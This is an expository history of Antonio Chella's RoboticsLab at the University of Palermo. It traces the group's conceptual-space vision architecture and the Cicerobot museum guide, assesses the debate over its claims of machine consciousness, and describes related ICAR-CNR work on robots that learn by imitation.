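# Antonio Chella's RoboticsLab at the University of Palermo: its history and people

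## Salvatore Gaglio, Marcello Frixione and the beginnings in artificial vision

Antonio Chella, professor of robotics, directs the RoboticsLab in the Department of Engineering of the University of Palermo, in Sicily. The lab became known for its attempts to build robots with some form of consciousness, a field called machine consciousness or artificial consciousness, and in recent years for robots that talk to themselves aloud. Chella also founded the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, which according to the University of Palermo's *Professor Antonio Chella* (2025) is now the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*.

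The lab's equipment is modest. The department's fact sheet, the University of Palermo's *Laboratorio di Robotica*, lists two Pepper robots and one NAO (both commercial humanoids) and some computer workstations. It also lists research on consciousness, the sense of self and inner speech, as well as a robot orchestra conductor, a robot meant to support healthy ageing and physiotherapy, and an avatar for an influencer.

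The main dispute about the lab is whether its turn to machine consciousness changed what the robots did, or mainly how their designers described them. Judging this requires knowing what the group had built earlier, which was an artificial vision system that Chella designed in the 1990s with the engineer Salvatore Gaglio and the philosopher Marcello Frixione.

### Three careers and a founding date

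Chella was born in Florence in 1961, studied in Palermo and stayed there. *Antonio Chella*, a profile on the website Conscious Robots, lists a degree in electronic engineering in 1988, a research post at the university from 1992, a doctorate in 1993 with a thesis on neural networks for robot vision, an associate professorship in 1998 and a full professorship in robotics in 2001.

Gaglio's career is harder to date. The University of Genoa's repository page *Gaglio, Salvatore* lists sixteen works, most of them medical: expert systems (programs that apply specialists' rules) for planning chemotherapy, and models of cell growth and HIV. By October 1991 he was co-editing the proceedings of an Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence congress held in Palermo. He taught artificial intelligence at the university and coordinated a doctoral programme, according to the profile *Salvatore Gaglio*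 from ICAR-CNR, a National Research Council institute where he also works. He is now an emeritus professor. The University of Palermo's *Laboratorio di Intelligenza Artificiale* lists him as head of a separate artificial intelligence laboratory, one floor above Chella's RoboticsLab.

Frixione came from the humanities. His *Curriculum vitae* lists a philosophy degree from Genoa in 1986 and a doctorate there in the philosophy of science in 1993. In 1997 he became a researcher in computer science in a department of communication sciences at the University of Salerno. He became associate professor of the philosophy and theory of languages there in 2002 and full professor in 2007, then moved back to Genoa in 2011. He describes his field as cognitive science and its philosophy, with the notion of a concept among his main topics. The vision system may reflect the combined training of the three researchers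 (neural networks, symbolic knowledge and a theory of concepts), but this is a guess based on their careers.

The only founding date for the lab is 1998, given in a notice titled *Robotics* by a partner, the Italian foundation Fondazione Mondo Digitale, which brought Palermo into a network for educational robotics. Neither the department's fact sheet nor the lab's GitHub profile, *RoboticsLab Unipa*, gives a year. The date is plausible because Chella became associate professor in 1998, and from 1997 to 2000 the University of Palermo coordinated a project for the Italian Space Agency on software to supervise a robotic arm in space.

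The joint research predates the lab by at least seven years. Chella and Frixione wrote *An Associative Link from Geometric to Symbolic Representations in Artificial Vision* (1991) with Edoardo Ardizzone and Franco Callari for that year's congress in Palermo. A year later, Gaglio co-wrote *Integrating Subsymbolic and Symbolic Processing in Artificial Vision* (Ardizzone, Chella and colleagues, 1992). Both titles name the problem the group worked on for the rest of the decade.

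### Between pixels and words

To plan or reason about what a camera sees, a program has to turn the camera's grid of numbers into sentences in some logical language, such as "there is a hammer on the box". In the 1990s, the two research communities closest to this problem mostly neglected it. Robot vision researchers tended to stop once they had reconstructed the shapes and motions in a scene, while knowledge representation researchers wrote elaborate logics and seldom asked how to connect their symbols to sensors.

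Gaglio (1995), in *Performance Aspects In A Complex Cognitive Architecture For Artificial Vision*, approached the difficulty through the theory of meaning that logicians use, in which the word "box" stands for a set of objects in an abstract model. This works well in theory, but a robot has only a camera and no access to the abstract model. The Palermo researchers replaced the abstract set with a region in a space of measurable shapes, so that "box" would stand for something the robot could compute from an image.

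Chella, Frixione and Gaglio (1997) published the full design in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* as *A cognitive architecture for artificial vision*. A cognitive architecture is a fixed design of the parts of an artificial mind and of how information passes between them. This one has three levels. The subsymbolic level processes sensor data, the linguistic level describes the scene in a formal language, and the conceptual level, which lies between them, supplies the things that the symbols refer to. The levels interact through a mechanism called the focus of attention, which explores the scene guided by expectations from stored knowledge and learned associations. The three built an experimental version and reported results from it.

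For the middle level they borrowed the idea of a conceptual space from Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish philosopher. The axes of a conceptual space are measurable qualities, such as pitch, volume or position, and the distance between two points measures how different two things are. Chella, Frixione and Gaglio were using the term by 1995, when they presented the conference paper *Knowledge representation for robotic vision based on conceptual spaces and attentive mechanisms*.

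### Shapes as points

*Conceptual Spaces for Computer Vision Representations*, a restatement from about 2000 by Chella, Frixione and Gaglio, gives the clearest account of the mathematics. Chella and Gaglio also listed a second affiliation, CERE-CNR, a National Research Council centre for the study of computer networks. In the system the paper describes, standard low-level algorithms first extract contours, edges and textures from the camera image. The system must then use these to recover solid shapes in a form that does not depend on the lighting or the camera's position.

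The solid shapes are superquadrics, a family that computer graphics already used. A superquadric is a stretched ball with two extra controls. Every point on its surface comes from two angles, η (from −90° to 90°, like latitude on a globe) and ω (all the way round, like longitude):

x = a₁ · (cos η)^ε₁ · (cos ω)^ε₂

y = a₂ · (cos η)^ε₁ · (sin ω)^ε₂

z = a₃ · (sin η)^ε₁

When a sine or cosine is negative, the usual convention is to raise its absolute value to the power and then restore the minus sign. The lengths a₁, a₂ and a₃ set the size along the three axes, measured from the centre. The exponent ε₁ sets the squareness of the vertical profile, and ε₂ sets that of the horizontal cross-section. If both exponents are 1 and the three lengths are equal, the shape is a sphere.

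The effect of the exponents is visible at a single point on the profile, η = 45°, where sine and cosine are both about 0.71. If all lengths are 1, the surface with ε₁ = 1 passes through (0.71, 0.71), which lies on a circle. With ε₁ = 0.2 both values rise to 0.93, and the surface comes close to the corner of a square. With ε₁ = 1.5 they fall to 0.59, and the shape begins to look pointed. So two small exponents give a box, while a small ε₁ with ε₂ = 1 gives a cylinder, which is square in profile and round in cross-section.

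These five numbers fix the shape. To place it in a room takes six more: three coordinates for its centre (p₁, p₂, p₃) and three angles for its orientation (φ, θ, ψ). The result is a vector of 11 numbers:

k = (a₁, a₂, a₃, ε₁, ε₂, p₁, p₂, p₃, φ, θ, ψ)

The group called such a point a knoxel, by analogy with "pixel". A knoxel is the smallest element of the conceptual level, as a pixel is of a camera image.

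The distance between two knoxels treats shape and placement separately, each with its own weight:

d(k, k′) = w₁ · ‖shape difference‖ + w₂ · ‖placement difference‖

The double bars mean ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Two identical boxes at opposite ends of a room count as the same if w₂ is zero, and only position and orientation matter if w₁ is zero.

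Gärdenfors proposed, in what he calls Criterion P, that a natural category occupies a convex region of some conceptual space. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For instance, only boxes of intermediate size lie between a small box and a large box. Natural categories, in the psychological sense meant here, are the ones children learn first and people apply fastest.

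Chella and colleagues had some evidence that their space behaves this way. In the 1992 work they had found that a single-layer perceptron could tell boxes, cylinders and spheres apart in practical cases. A single-layer perceptron, one of the simplest neural classifiers, computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and compares it with a threshold, which amounts to dividing the space with a flat boundary. They took this as proof that the categories are convex, but two scattered, hollow or horseshoe-shaped sets can also lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary. The result shows only that each category fits inside its own convex region, separate from the others. The choice of superquadrics had made this likely from the start, since one exponent, ε₂, largely distinguishes a box from a cylinder.

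### The hammer

Few objects are a single box or cylinder, so the architecture represents a composite object as a set of knoxels. A hammer, the usual example, has one knoxel for the handle and one for the head. The concept "hammer" is then a pair of regions, one containing typical handles and the other typical heads. In the symbolic knowledge base, the word "hammer" has two links, labelled "has-handle" and "has-head".

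The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the papers. Lengths are in centimetres, measured from the centre outwards, and the origin is the middle of an upright handle.

- Handle: k₁ = (1, 1, 15, 0.2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), a cylinder 30 cm long and 2 cm thick.
- Head: k₂ = (6, 2, 2, 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0, 17, 0, 0, 0), a block 12 cm wide, sitting on top of the handle.

The shape entries differ by 5, 1, −13, 0 and −0.8. The squares of these differences add up to 195.64, and the square root of that sum is about 14.0. The centres are 17 cm apart and the angles agree, so the placement difference is 17. With both weights at 1, the distance from handle to head is 31.0.

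Suppose the system has stored k₁ as its example of a handle, and the camera detects two upright cylinders. One is another hammer's handle, 24 cm long and 40 cm from the stored position. The other is a tin can, 10 cm tall and 8 cm across, whose centre is 5 cm from that position.

| Compared with k₁ | Shape difference | Placement difference | Distance, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1 | Distance, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.1 |
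|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other handle | 3.0 | 40 | 43.0 | 7.0 |
| Tin can | 10.9 | 5 | 15.9 | 11.4 |

With equal weights, the system rates the can as more similar to a handle than the other handle is. When placement counts for a tenth as much, the order reverses. The system's measure of similarity therefore depends a good deal on the weights, which someone has to set.

### Where to look next

A pair of regions is not quite enough to define a hammer, because a rod in one corner of the room and a block in another would also put one knoxel in each region. The order and place in which the system looks for the parts tie them together, and the focus of attention controls both. Chella and colleagues describe it as a spot of light that scans the scene, and also as a free-flying robot that moves through conceptual space from one target point to the next. It starts with a zone where one of the object's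 knoxels should be. If there is a knoxel there, the search moves to the zone for the next part, and continues until there is enough evidence to assert that the object is present.

Two kinds of expectation guide the search. In the linguistic mode, expectations come from the symbolic knowledge base. Suppose the system has found a long thin cylinder. The knowledge base describes a hammer as having a handle and a head, and the cylinder could be the handle, so the system hypothesizes that a hammer is present and searches the part of conceptual space where the head should be. If it finds a suitable block, the linguistic level can add a statement that the scene contains a hammer.

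The associative mode relies on what has occurred together before. After several scenes in which a hammer lay near a box, the system links the two, and the next time it recognises a hammer, it also looks for a box nearby. It does this without needing a rule about hammers and boxes in the knowledge base.

Both modes use a Hopfield network with time-delayed connections. A plain Hopfield network settles into whichever stored pattern is closest to its input and stays there. Delayed connections move it on to another pattern some time after it has settled, so it can store a sequence, such as handle and then head, and play it back.

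This early work is described in terms of perception, attention and expectation. Consciousness appears in neither the summary of the 1997 paper nor the restatement of about 2000, although the same three men published *A cognitive architecture for robot self-consciousness* in 2008. An active search driven by expectations was thus in place at Palermo years before the 2008 paper, as a solution to a computer vision problem.

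### Rivals and unsolved problems

The case for conceptual spaces rested largely on a comparison with three other ways of representing objects. Like conceptual spaces, feature spaces describe an object as a list of numbers with a distance between lists, but the numbers usually stay close to the raw image, and the object is not divided into parts. Recognition by components, associated with the psychologist Irving Biederman, breaks objects into simple solids, but it needs an explicit graph of the relations between them and offers no ready measure of how similar two shapes are. In Shimon Edelman's Chorus of Prototypes, an object is a list of its distances from objects already in memory, so the coordinates have no meaning by themselves and the object's parts are again not represented.

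Chella and colleagues claimed that their framework generalises these approaches because it combines meaningful features, parts and a metric. As a description of the design, this is fair. A knoxel includes its own position and orientation, so the relation between head and handle can be recovered by subtraction, without a separate graph. They granted that the result is a particular kind of recognition by components. But they compared what each scheme can express and did not test the schemes on the same images, so the comparison does not show whether the Palermo system recognised things more reliably than its rivals. The framework also depends on fitting superquadrics to camera data, for which the group pointed to existing techniques. This suits hammers and chairs well, but there is no obvious way to describe a tree or a crumpled shirt with a few boxes and cylinders.

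Chella, Frixione and Gaglio named two open problems, which were how to define the dimensions of a conceptual space correctly and how to find a metric that captures the relevant relations between shapes. The distance formula shows why these are serious. It adds lengths to exponents, which have no unit. In centimetres, a handle 6 cm shorter than k₁ is at a shape distance of 3, while a handle of the same size as k₁ but with a square section is at 0.8 and so counts as more similar. In metres, the first distance drops to 0.03 and the second stays at 0.8, so the ranking reverses although the scene is the same. The angles are also a problem, because a quarter turn of a round handle about its own axis changes an entry in the vector but makes no visible difference. Weights can correct such cases one at a time, but there was no principle for choosing them.

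In *Understanding dynamic scenes* (2000), Chella, Frixione and Gaglio extended the architecture from still objects to processes and actions, which they also defined as structures in a conceptual space. They illustrated it with a vision system that observed people moving about and interacting. For a robot that has to act among people, this was a larger step than any refinement of the space's metric would have been.

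Chella and Frixione were still pursuing the idea in 2017, when they and the cognitive scientist Antonio Lieto argued in *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* that such spaces could serve as a common language between the different kinds of representation inside an artificial mind. By then there was a new rival approach, word embeddings, which place words as points in a space of many dimensions computed from large amounts of text. The three objected that the axes of such a space are essentially meaningless, whereas those of a conceptual space correspond to real properties of things. This advantage is real, but it depends on a person choosing the axes, and how to choose them was the first of the problems the group had left open around 2000.

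## The move to machine consciousness and the dispute over it

In April 2005 Chella, Frixione and Gaglio presented their architecture at a symposium on machine consciousness in Hatfield, England. Their paper, *Planning by imagination in Cicerobot, a robot for museum tours*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness* (2005), published by AISB, a British society for artificial intelligence. Researchers in the field had already held at least six meetings in Europe and the United States since 2001.

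### From knoxel to c-knoxel

The new vocabulary is clearest in the group's definition of its basic term, the knoxel. Around 2000 this was the smallest element of the conceptual level. In the AISB paper it became a "c-knoxel", the "primitive element of robot artificial consciousness" as well as of knowledge. In *In Search of Computational Correlates of Artificial Qualia*, written for a 2009 conference, Chella and Gaglio (2008) returned to plain "knoxel" and repeated the definition almost word for word, but without the reference to consciousness. In both papers the term referred to a point representing a moving 3D shape.

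The group based its use of the new word on two theories of consciousness. The linguist Ray Jackendoff had argued in 1987 that people are aware only of representations at a level between raw sensory processing and abstract thought. The Palermo architecture had a middle level, so the group located the robot's consciousness there. The psychologist Bernard Baars had proposed that information becomes conscious when it enters a "global workspace" that the mind's specialised processes share. Conceptual space looked like such a workspace, since both the vision routines and the symbolic reasoner read from and wrote to it.

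Both theories were fitted onto a structure that dated from 1997. Set beside the vision designs of 1997 and 2000, the 2005 architecture looks like this:

| Part | Vision designs, 1997 and 2000 | Cicerobot, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Three levels | Sensor data, conceptual space, language | The same, with consciousness in the middle |
| A point in the space | A shape, later a shape with its motion | The same, plus marks such as "perceived" or "imagined" |
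| Two modes of expectation | Guide the search for objects and their parts | Also propose actions |
| Planning | Not part of the design | Simulates the outcomes of actions |

The treatment of motion continued the 2000 work on dynamic scenes. When an object moves, some of the numbers that describe it change over time. The group broke each changing number into a sum of regular waves, as in Fourier analysis, and gave each wave its own axis. One point could then describe both a shape and a simple movement, and an object at rest had zeros on all the extra axes.

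The system had earlier used the two modes of expectation to decide where to look for the head of a hammer. Chella and his co-authors now applied them to planning. They described planning from the symbolic knowledge base as a sort of conscious planning, because the robot has symbols for the steps of its reasoning. They described planning by learned association as unconscious, because only the results reach conceptual space.

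The mark for "imagined", however, changed what the robot could do. It is a single yes-or-no entry, which the group took from Jackendoff. Without it, a robot that stored an imagined clear corridor next to the real blocked one could not tell which it was about to drive into. The mark lets one geometry represent what is in front of the robot, what it is trying to bring about and what it should avoid, which planning requires.

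### Cicerobot at work

Cicerobot was an RWI B21, a wheeled research robot, with a laser rangefinder, sonar, and stereo cameras on a head that could turn and tilt. Users gave it orders from a hand-held computer with a GPS receiver that supplied their position. The group intended it to guide visitors around the Department of Computer Engineering in Palermo and the Archaeological Museum of Agrigento, on Sicily's south coast.

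To make a plan, the software starts from the current situation and a goal *g*. The two modes of expectation propose possible actions, each with an expected result (*e₁*, *e₂* and so on). One rule the group gave for choosing between them is to take the action whose result lies nearest the goal:

choose the action *i* with the smallest ‖*eᵢ* − *g*‖

The software then treats that result as the current situation and repeats the procedure until it has a complete plan, before the robot moves. The rule is short-sighted, since a step towards the goal can lead into a dead end, but the robot meets the dead end in simulation first. The software also uses geometry to check whether a path is clear, whereas STRIPS, the classic planner of 1971, has to infer this from a list of logical statements.

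In one run, the user asked the robot to photograph a particular museum object and then come to the user. The robot was in the middle of one room and had to reach a marked spot in another. It drew up a rough symbolic plan and simulated carrying it out. In the simulation, it hit the edge of a table on the way to the door. The knowledge base classified this as a blocked path and supplied the action "avoid", whose expected effect is a free path, so the software searched for a way around the table and revised the plan.

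During the real drive, a person walked into the robot's path, and it stopped and began to turn until the person had moved on. Then it found people standing on its goal. After simulating several failed attempts to reach it, the robot changed its plan, for example by heading for another copy of the object, and finally went to the user.

Chella and colleagues reported the same behaviours at the museum. They gave no success rates and no comparison with an ordinary planner, and they admitted that reconstructing a scene in real time was feasible only with a few slow-moving objects. But the run does show a robot revising a planned route before taking it, which the earlier vision system could not do.

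### The perception loop

The robot worked at the museum from January to June 2005 and, with a revised architecture, from March to July 2006. Chella and Macaluso (2007), in *A Cognitive Robot Architecture Based on 3D Simulator of Robot and Environment*, described the revision, which mainly keeps the robot from getting lost. A robot can estimate its position by counting the turns of its wheels, a method known as odometry, but wheels slip and the errors add up. The perception loop corrects them by comparing what the camera sees with what it ought to see:

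1. The controller sends a motor command *M* to the wheels and a copy of it to a 3D simulator, which contains a model of the museum and of the robot.
2. The camera takes an image *S*. The simulator computes an image *S′*, the view from where it believes the robot to be.
3. A comparator matches the long vertical edges in the two images and calculates an error *ε* from the distortion between them.
4. The simulator uses *ε* to correct its position and sends a 3D description *P* of the surroundings to the controller, which adjusts the route.

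The simulator tracks many possible positions at once with a method called a particle filter. In an invented example, the camera shows the edge of a column 300 pixels from the left of the picture, and the filter holds three guesses of the robot's position. The simulated edge appears at 200 pixels for the first guess, 290 for the second and 380 for the third. The errors are 100, 10 and 80 pixels, so the filter keeps the second guess and drops the others. When the robot moves, the filter applies the same movement command to the remaining guess, scatters new guesses around it and compares again.

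Chella and Macaluso went beyond navigation when they wrote that the simulated image "constitutes the phenomenal experience of the robot", that is, how things feel or look to it. Chella and Gaglio used almost the same words about the process of reconstruction and matching, but in the same paper they spoke of "artificial qualia" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience) only in a "somewhat metaphorical sense" and did not assume that the robot really experienced anything. They cited a 1984 paper on perception, co-written by Gaglio, for the idea of checking an internal model against incoming visual data, so the idea is about twenty years older than the group's interest in machine consciousness.

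The museum test compared Cicerobot with a robot that relied on odometry alone. Their routes were nearly identical at first, drifted apart, came together as the robots turned back along a corridor, and then separated again. Chella and Macaluso concluded that their architecture made the robot more precise. It very probably did, although a gap between the two routes does not by itself show which was closer to the intended one.

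Chella and Gaglio drew the broader conclusion that a robot with artificial phenomenology does complex tasks better than an "unconscious" reactive one. The test cannot support this because the other robot had no visual correction, so the comparison measures the benefit of having it. Particle filters were already in the robotics textbooks, and in 1999 Wolfram Burgard and colleagues had described a museum guide robot without appealing to consciousness.

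### Robots that perceive themselves

The theory of consciousness had more influence on the next design. Chella, Frixione and Gaglio (2008), in *A cognitive architecture for robot self-consciousness*, distinguished a robot's first-order perception of the outside world from its higher-order perception of its own inner world. They proposed that higher-order perception is the basis of self-consciousness in a robot.

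The group introduced second-order points in conceptual space to represent agents that can reflect on themselves, such as the robot, a person or another robot with some capacity for introspection. An ordinary knoxel stands for a shape, such as a column. Recognising objects such as hammers does not require second-order points. In principle, a guide robot with these points could work out that a visitor facing the wrong way has not seen the exhibit, whereas a guide without them would represent the visitor only as a moving cylinder to steer around. The group built the higher-order architecture into a guide robot for the university's botanical garden and tested it there.

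Chella and colleagues called the model effective but admitted that it strained the computers of the time. They also left open how a robot could summarise its past experiences. This matters because the "flow of consciousness" described in the AISB paper requires the robot to keep, at every moment, everything its conceptual space has contained since it was first switched on.

### Manzotti, the manifesto and the journal

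Chella's main partner in arguing publicly for machine consciousness was Riccardo Manzotti, now at IULM University in Milan. In November 2005 they organised a two-day workshop in Agrigento. In their announcement, on Conscious Robots' *International Workshop on Artificial Consciousness 2005* page, they wrote that humanoids such as Honda's ASIMO were impressive machines with poor perception and cognition, and concluded that the next generation would need some form of artificial consciousness. They distinguished the "hard problem" of why there is any felt experience at all from the role of consciousness in controlling behaviour, and said that the field was working mainly on control.

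Chella and Manzotti then edited *Artificial Consciousness* (2007), a collection of fifteen papers, and in the same year ran a symposium on AI and consciousness for the main American AI association, the AAAI. Conscious Robots (2008) announced the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness (IJMC)*, with Chella as editor-in-chief, which aimed to bring together research scattered over many unrelated journals. The first issue came out in June 2009. The journal is still published, now as the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*, although much of the early enthusiasm for the field has faded. Kanai (2025), a researcher at the Japanese company Araya, announced that he had taken over as editor-in-chief.

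The first issue carried the lab's manifesto, *Machine consciousness*. In it, Chella and Manzotti (2009) presented the subject as both a technological challenge and a new approach to scientific and theoretical problems that AI and robotics had not solved satisfactorily.

In the chapter *Artificial Consciousness*, which shares its title with their earlier collection, Chella and Manzotti (2011) argued at length for trying to build conscious machines. Animals and people are conscious, and they are also far better than machines at acting independently, recovering from surprises, grasping meanings and combining information. Perhaps AI has left out something that these abilities share. Chella and Manzotti's best example is a robot that collects drink cans. It may get better at the task, but collecting cans remains its goal, while a teenager takes up new aims all the time. If consciousness has something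 to do with this difference, trying to build it is a sensible way to make a more flexible robot. They also argued that natural selection would hardly have produced felt experience if creatures could have had all its advantages without it.

The evolutionary argument is weak, since a trait can spread as a by-product of another, useful trait. The argument about goals is based on a real shortcoming of the robots of the time, but Cicerobot shared it, because the user gave it its errands and its programmers wrote its rules for choosing between actions.

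Ron Chrisley, Rob Clowes and Steve Torrance, who chaired the Hatfield symposium, described a more modest defence in the AISB volume. They explained that many people in the field took an "engineering" approach and left the philosophical doubts aside. These researchers would be satisfied with a machine that does the kinds of things humans need consciousness to do. In this sense, "conscious" describes a design goal, and a robot that imagines its route and keeps a model of itself has moved towards that goal.

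### The collective review

Nine researchers reviewed the 2007 collection for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, dividing its chapters among themselves and publishing their reviews as one article, "Assessing Artificial Consciousness" (Aleksander, Awret and colleagues, 2008). Each chapter had a single reviewer, whom the article does not identify, so the verdict on Chella's chapter is one person's opinion. The nine were not opponents of the field. They included Chrisley, Clowes, Torrance and the engineer Igor Aleksander. The Palermo group had said its architecture met Aleksander's requirements for minimal consciousness.

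Chella had written that new robots would need some form of artificial consciousness because they would have to attend to what matters around them, choose their own goals and decide how to reach them. The reviewer did not see why this required consciousness. Lego robots in first-year university courses, the reviewer wrote, already cope with new versions of the Wumpus World, a standard exercise in which an agent explores a cave full of hazards, and nobody calls them conscious. The reviewer also said that the diagram of Cicerobot's "conscious perception loop" showed an ordinary flow of data, and that "perception loop" would have been enough. The reviewer judged the engineering competent but said that using loaded philosophical terms for fairly standard processes does not give a machine the properties those terms describe.

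The comparison with Lego robots is a little unfair to what Chella wrote, because students' robots do not choose their own goals. But Cicerobot did not choose its own goals either, so the objection still applies to the robot, if not to Chella's sentence. The reviewer was right about the loop, because removing the word "conscious" from its description changes none of the steps from *M* to *P*.

Gaglio's chapter in the same book was reviewed more favourably. Its reviewer thought that conceptual spaces might neatly solve the problem of how symbols get their meaning, which was the group's original subject, but complained that the part on the robot's self was too short to show how the self fitted in.

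The closest thing to a reply is a passage in the 2011 chapter, where Chella and Manzotti conceded a good deal by making much the same point as the reviewer had made about the loop. They criticised researchers who give the boxes in their diagrams suggestive names such as "emotional module" or "pain center". They wrote that such labels are theoretical claims that someone has to justify elsewhere, or "explanatory debts that have yet to be discharged", a phrase they took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

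Two of the nine, Chrisley and Selmer Bringsjord, have worked with Chella despite the disagreement. World Scientific's *Editorial Board* page for the journal lists both as advisers under his editorship. Bringsjord was also one of the four editors of the e-book *Consciousness in Humanoid Robots* (Chella, Cangelosi et al., 2019).

### The intermediate level fallacy

Chella himself made a more damaging criticism. Manzotti and Chella (2018), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Consciousness and the Intermediate Level Fallacy*, accused most of the field of a two-step mistake. Researchers first pick something physical or functional that is easier to handle than consciousness, such as a workspace, integrated information or a body. They then weaken the notion of consciousness until it means no more than the thing they picked. This leaves unexplained why a workspace, for example, should involve any experience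 at all.

Manzotti and Chella use global workspace theory as one of their main examples. They object that it reduces being conscious to having centralised access to information, and that nobody has shown why such access could not be unconscious. They do not mention Cicerobot or cite the papers on its architecture, but the group's own position in 2005 was a clear case of what they describe. The group had said then that conceptual space works as a workspace, in agreement with Baars, and that consciousness arises there because Jackendoff's theory puts it at an intermediate level.

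How much this objection counts against the earlier design depends on what the group was claiming. If the claim was that Cicerobot had experiences, the objection defeats the argument but does not rule out the conclusion, since Manzotti and Chella allow that a robot built on a mistaken theory might still be conscious because of its physical make-up. If "conscious" meant only that the robot could plan, attend and represent itself, the group used the word loosely but committed no fallacy. That defence fits the 2005 Agrigento announcement, which put control first, but by 2018 Chella and Manzotti had rejected it, arguing that work on the functions of consciousness alone leaves out the real issue. In either case, the objection does not affect the planner or the loop, since neither needs a theory of experience to work.

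They propose that experience is identical with the external objects a body deals with. They argue that when someone sees a banana, nothing in the head is yellow and curved, but the banana is, so the experience is the banana. They explain dreams and hallucinations by saying that objects met in the past can go on having effects through the nervous system, though they grant that this needs much more discussion. Their proposal is also open to the question they put to everyone else. They say that the body needs sensory, motor and cognitive capability, but they do not explain why such a body's dealings with a banana should amount to an experience when a supermarket scanner's do not.

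The 2018 theory also changes how the lab's earlier work is interpreted. The 2007 account identified the robot's experience with the simulated image *S′*. In 2011 Chella and Manzotti placed the physical basis of experience in the causal exchange between the robot and its surroundings, and explicitly ruled out internally generated images as that basis. On the 2018 view, the experience of a museum column would be the column itself, and *S′* would have no special part in it. Cicerobot's behaviour in Agrigento could not have shown which of the three views was correct.

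## Ignazio Infantino, ICAR-CNR and the wider group

Several of Chella's regular co-authors work for the National Research Council (CNR) rather than the university, at the Palermo branch of its institute for high-performance computing and networking (ICAR-CNR). One of them, Ignazio Infantino, worked with Chella on robots that learn by watching people, while Chella was also presenting Cicerobot as a step towards machine consciousness. The imitation robots are a useful comparison with Cicerobot because they also relied on conceptual spaces, but their designers did not call them conscious.

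### University and council

The council founded ICAR in May 2001 and opened it in June 2002, according to CNR's *Institute for high performance computing and networking (ICAR)*. Its headquarters are at Rende, in Calabria, and it has branches in Naples and Palermo. The Palermo branch probably absorbed CERE-CNR, the computer networks centre that Chella and Gaglio listed as an affiliation around 2000. The evidence is the career of Lo Re, who won a permanent senior post at CERE in October 2000 and was an elected member of ICAR's institute committee by September 2002, with no change of job listed in between (Lo Re, 2025).

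University professors can hold research appointments at ICAR, CNR's *Istituto di Calcolo e Reti ad Alte Prestazioni*. ICAR-CNR lists Chella as a research associate in its Cognitive Systems for Robotics group. Gaglio also takes part in the group, and ICAR-CNR gives the University of Palermo as his home institution. Neither is among the 25 people on CNR's own list of ICAR staff in Palermo. That list includes Infantino, Giovanni Pilato and Riccardo Rizzo as senior researchers, and Agnese Augello and Filippo Vella as researchers. Chella, Rosario Sorbello and Valeria Seidita belong to the university, as Gaglio did before he became emeritus.

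The two groups overlap. Chella and Gaglio are among ICAR-CNR's people, though ICAR has its own robotics laboratory in Palermo, Cognitive Robotics and Social Sensing. In the *Proceedings of the 6th International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Cognition* (2019), which Chella and Infantino edited with Antonio Lieto, Chella gave both affiliations and Infantino gave only ICAR.

### From a space arm to a robotic hand

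Infantino began by working on artificial vision, specifically the group's old problem of turning images into logical statements. Infantino (1999), in *An artificial high-level vision agent*, described software that interpreted video of SPIDER, a robot arm for experiments in space. The software estimated the arm's 3D movements and described them in symbols, so that a scientist could follow what the arm was doing. This work was probably part of the project that the university coordinated for the Italian Space Agency.

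Infantino also worked on reconstructing buildings from ordinary photographs without first calibrating the cameras. He used a map to supply the missing geometry. Because a façade is roughly flat, a simple formula can describe how its outline changes between the map and a photograph. This gives a first estimate of how the camera projected the scene, and matching further points to the map improves it. Once the software has the projection for two photographs, it can place a point in space where the two lines of sight meet.

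In *Visual Control of a Robotic Hand* (2003), Infantino next described a system that tracked a person's fingertips with stereo cameras and reproduced the movements on a mechanical hand. The software had to work out how far to bend each joint to bring the robot's fingertips to the matching positions, a problem called inverse kinematics.

For example, if a simplified finger has two segments, 4 cm and 3 cm long, and its tip is 7 cm from the knuckle, the finger is straight. If the tip is 5 cm away, the two segments and the line from knuckle to tip form a right-angled triangle (4² + 3² = 5²), so the joint has bent by 90°. The same distance would also fit a finger bent backwards. A model of how hands move can exclude such solutions, and Infantino (2005) used one in *A Cognitive Architecture for Robotic Hand Posture Learning* to find an acceptable solution quickly.

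In *A Posture Sequence Learning System for an Anthropomorphic Robotic Hand*, Chella, Dindo and colleagues (2004) used a cognitive architecture to control the hand. The co-authors included Infantino, Haris Dindo and Irene Macaluso, who later worked with Chella on Cicerobot's perception loop. The architecture represented gestures in conceptual spaces, so the hand could respond to a gesture as well as copy it. CNR suggested that copying could be used to handle dangerous materials by remote control, and responding could be used in rehabilitation and games. The researchers tested the system on Rock Paper Scissors, which a player can't win by only copying the opponent.

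In another version of the game, the hand's architecture included a model of emotions. *Emotions in a cognitive architecture for human robot interactions* (Chella and Infantino, 2004) also defines this model in conceptual spaces. Seven years later, Chella and Manzotti criticised researchers who label a part of their diagram "emotional module", a criticism that may also apply to the hand's architecture.

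### Copying the goal

A robot that copies a person's movements exactly fails when someone moves the objects. Chella, Dindo and Infantino therefore built ConSCIS, a system that copies the effect of an action. *A Cognitive Framework for Imitation Learning* (2006) describes their tests of it on a PUMA 200 industrial arm with a humanlike hand. In *Learning High-Level Tasks through Imitation* (2006), they taught an arm and hand to assemble objects.

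*Learning through Observation and Imitation* (2008), by Chella, Dindo and Gaglio, explains how the system works. During a demonstration, the system records each object's shape, colour and position, tracks the person's hand, and divides the hand's motion into actions such as grasping and releasing. If an object is new, the robot asks the user about it. The system represents shapes and colours in one conceptual space and positions and spatial relations in another.

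The software then sorts the objects into three categories. Any object that the person moved, or used as a reference point for placing another, is "relevant". An object that started out close to a relevant one is part of the "situation", and everything else is "context". The designers chose the cutoff distance by experiment.

When the robot later sees a new arrangement, it has to choose which demonstration to follow. It pairs the objects in front of it with those in each stored demonstration and adds up weighted points for the same shape, colour and starting arrangement. It then follows the demonstration with the highest score, or the most recent of them if there is a tie.

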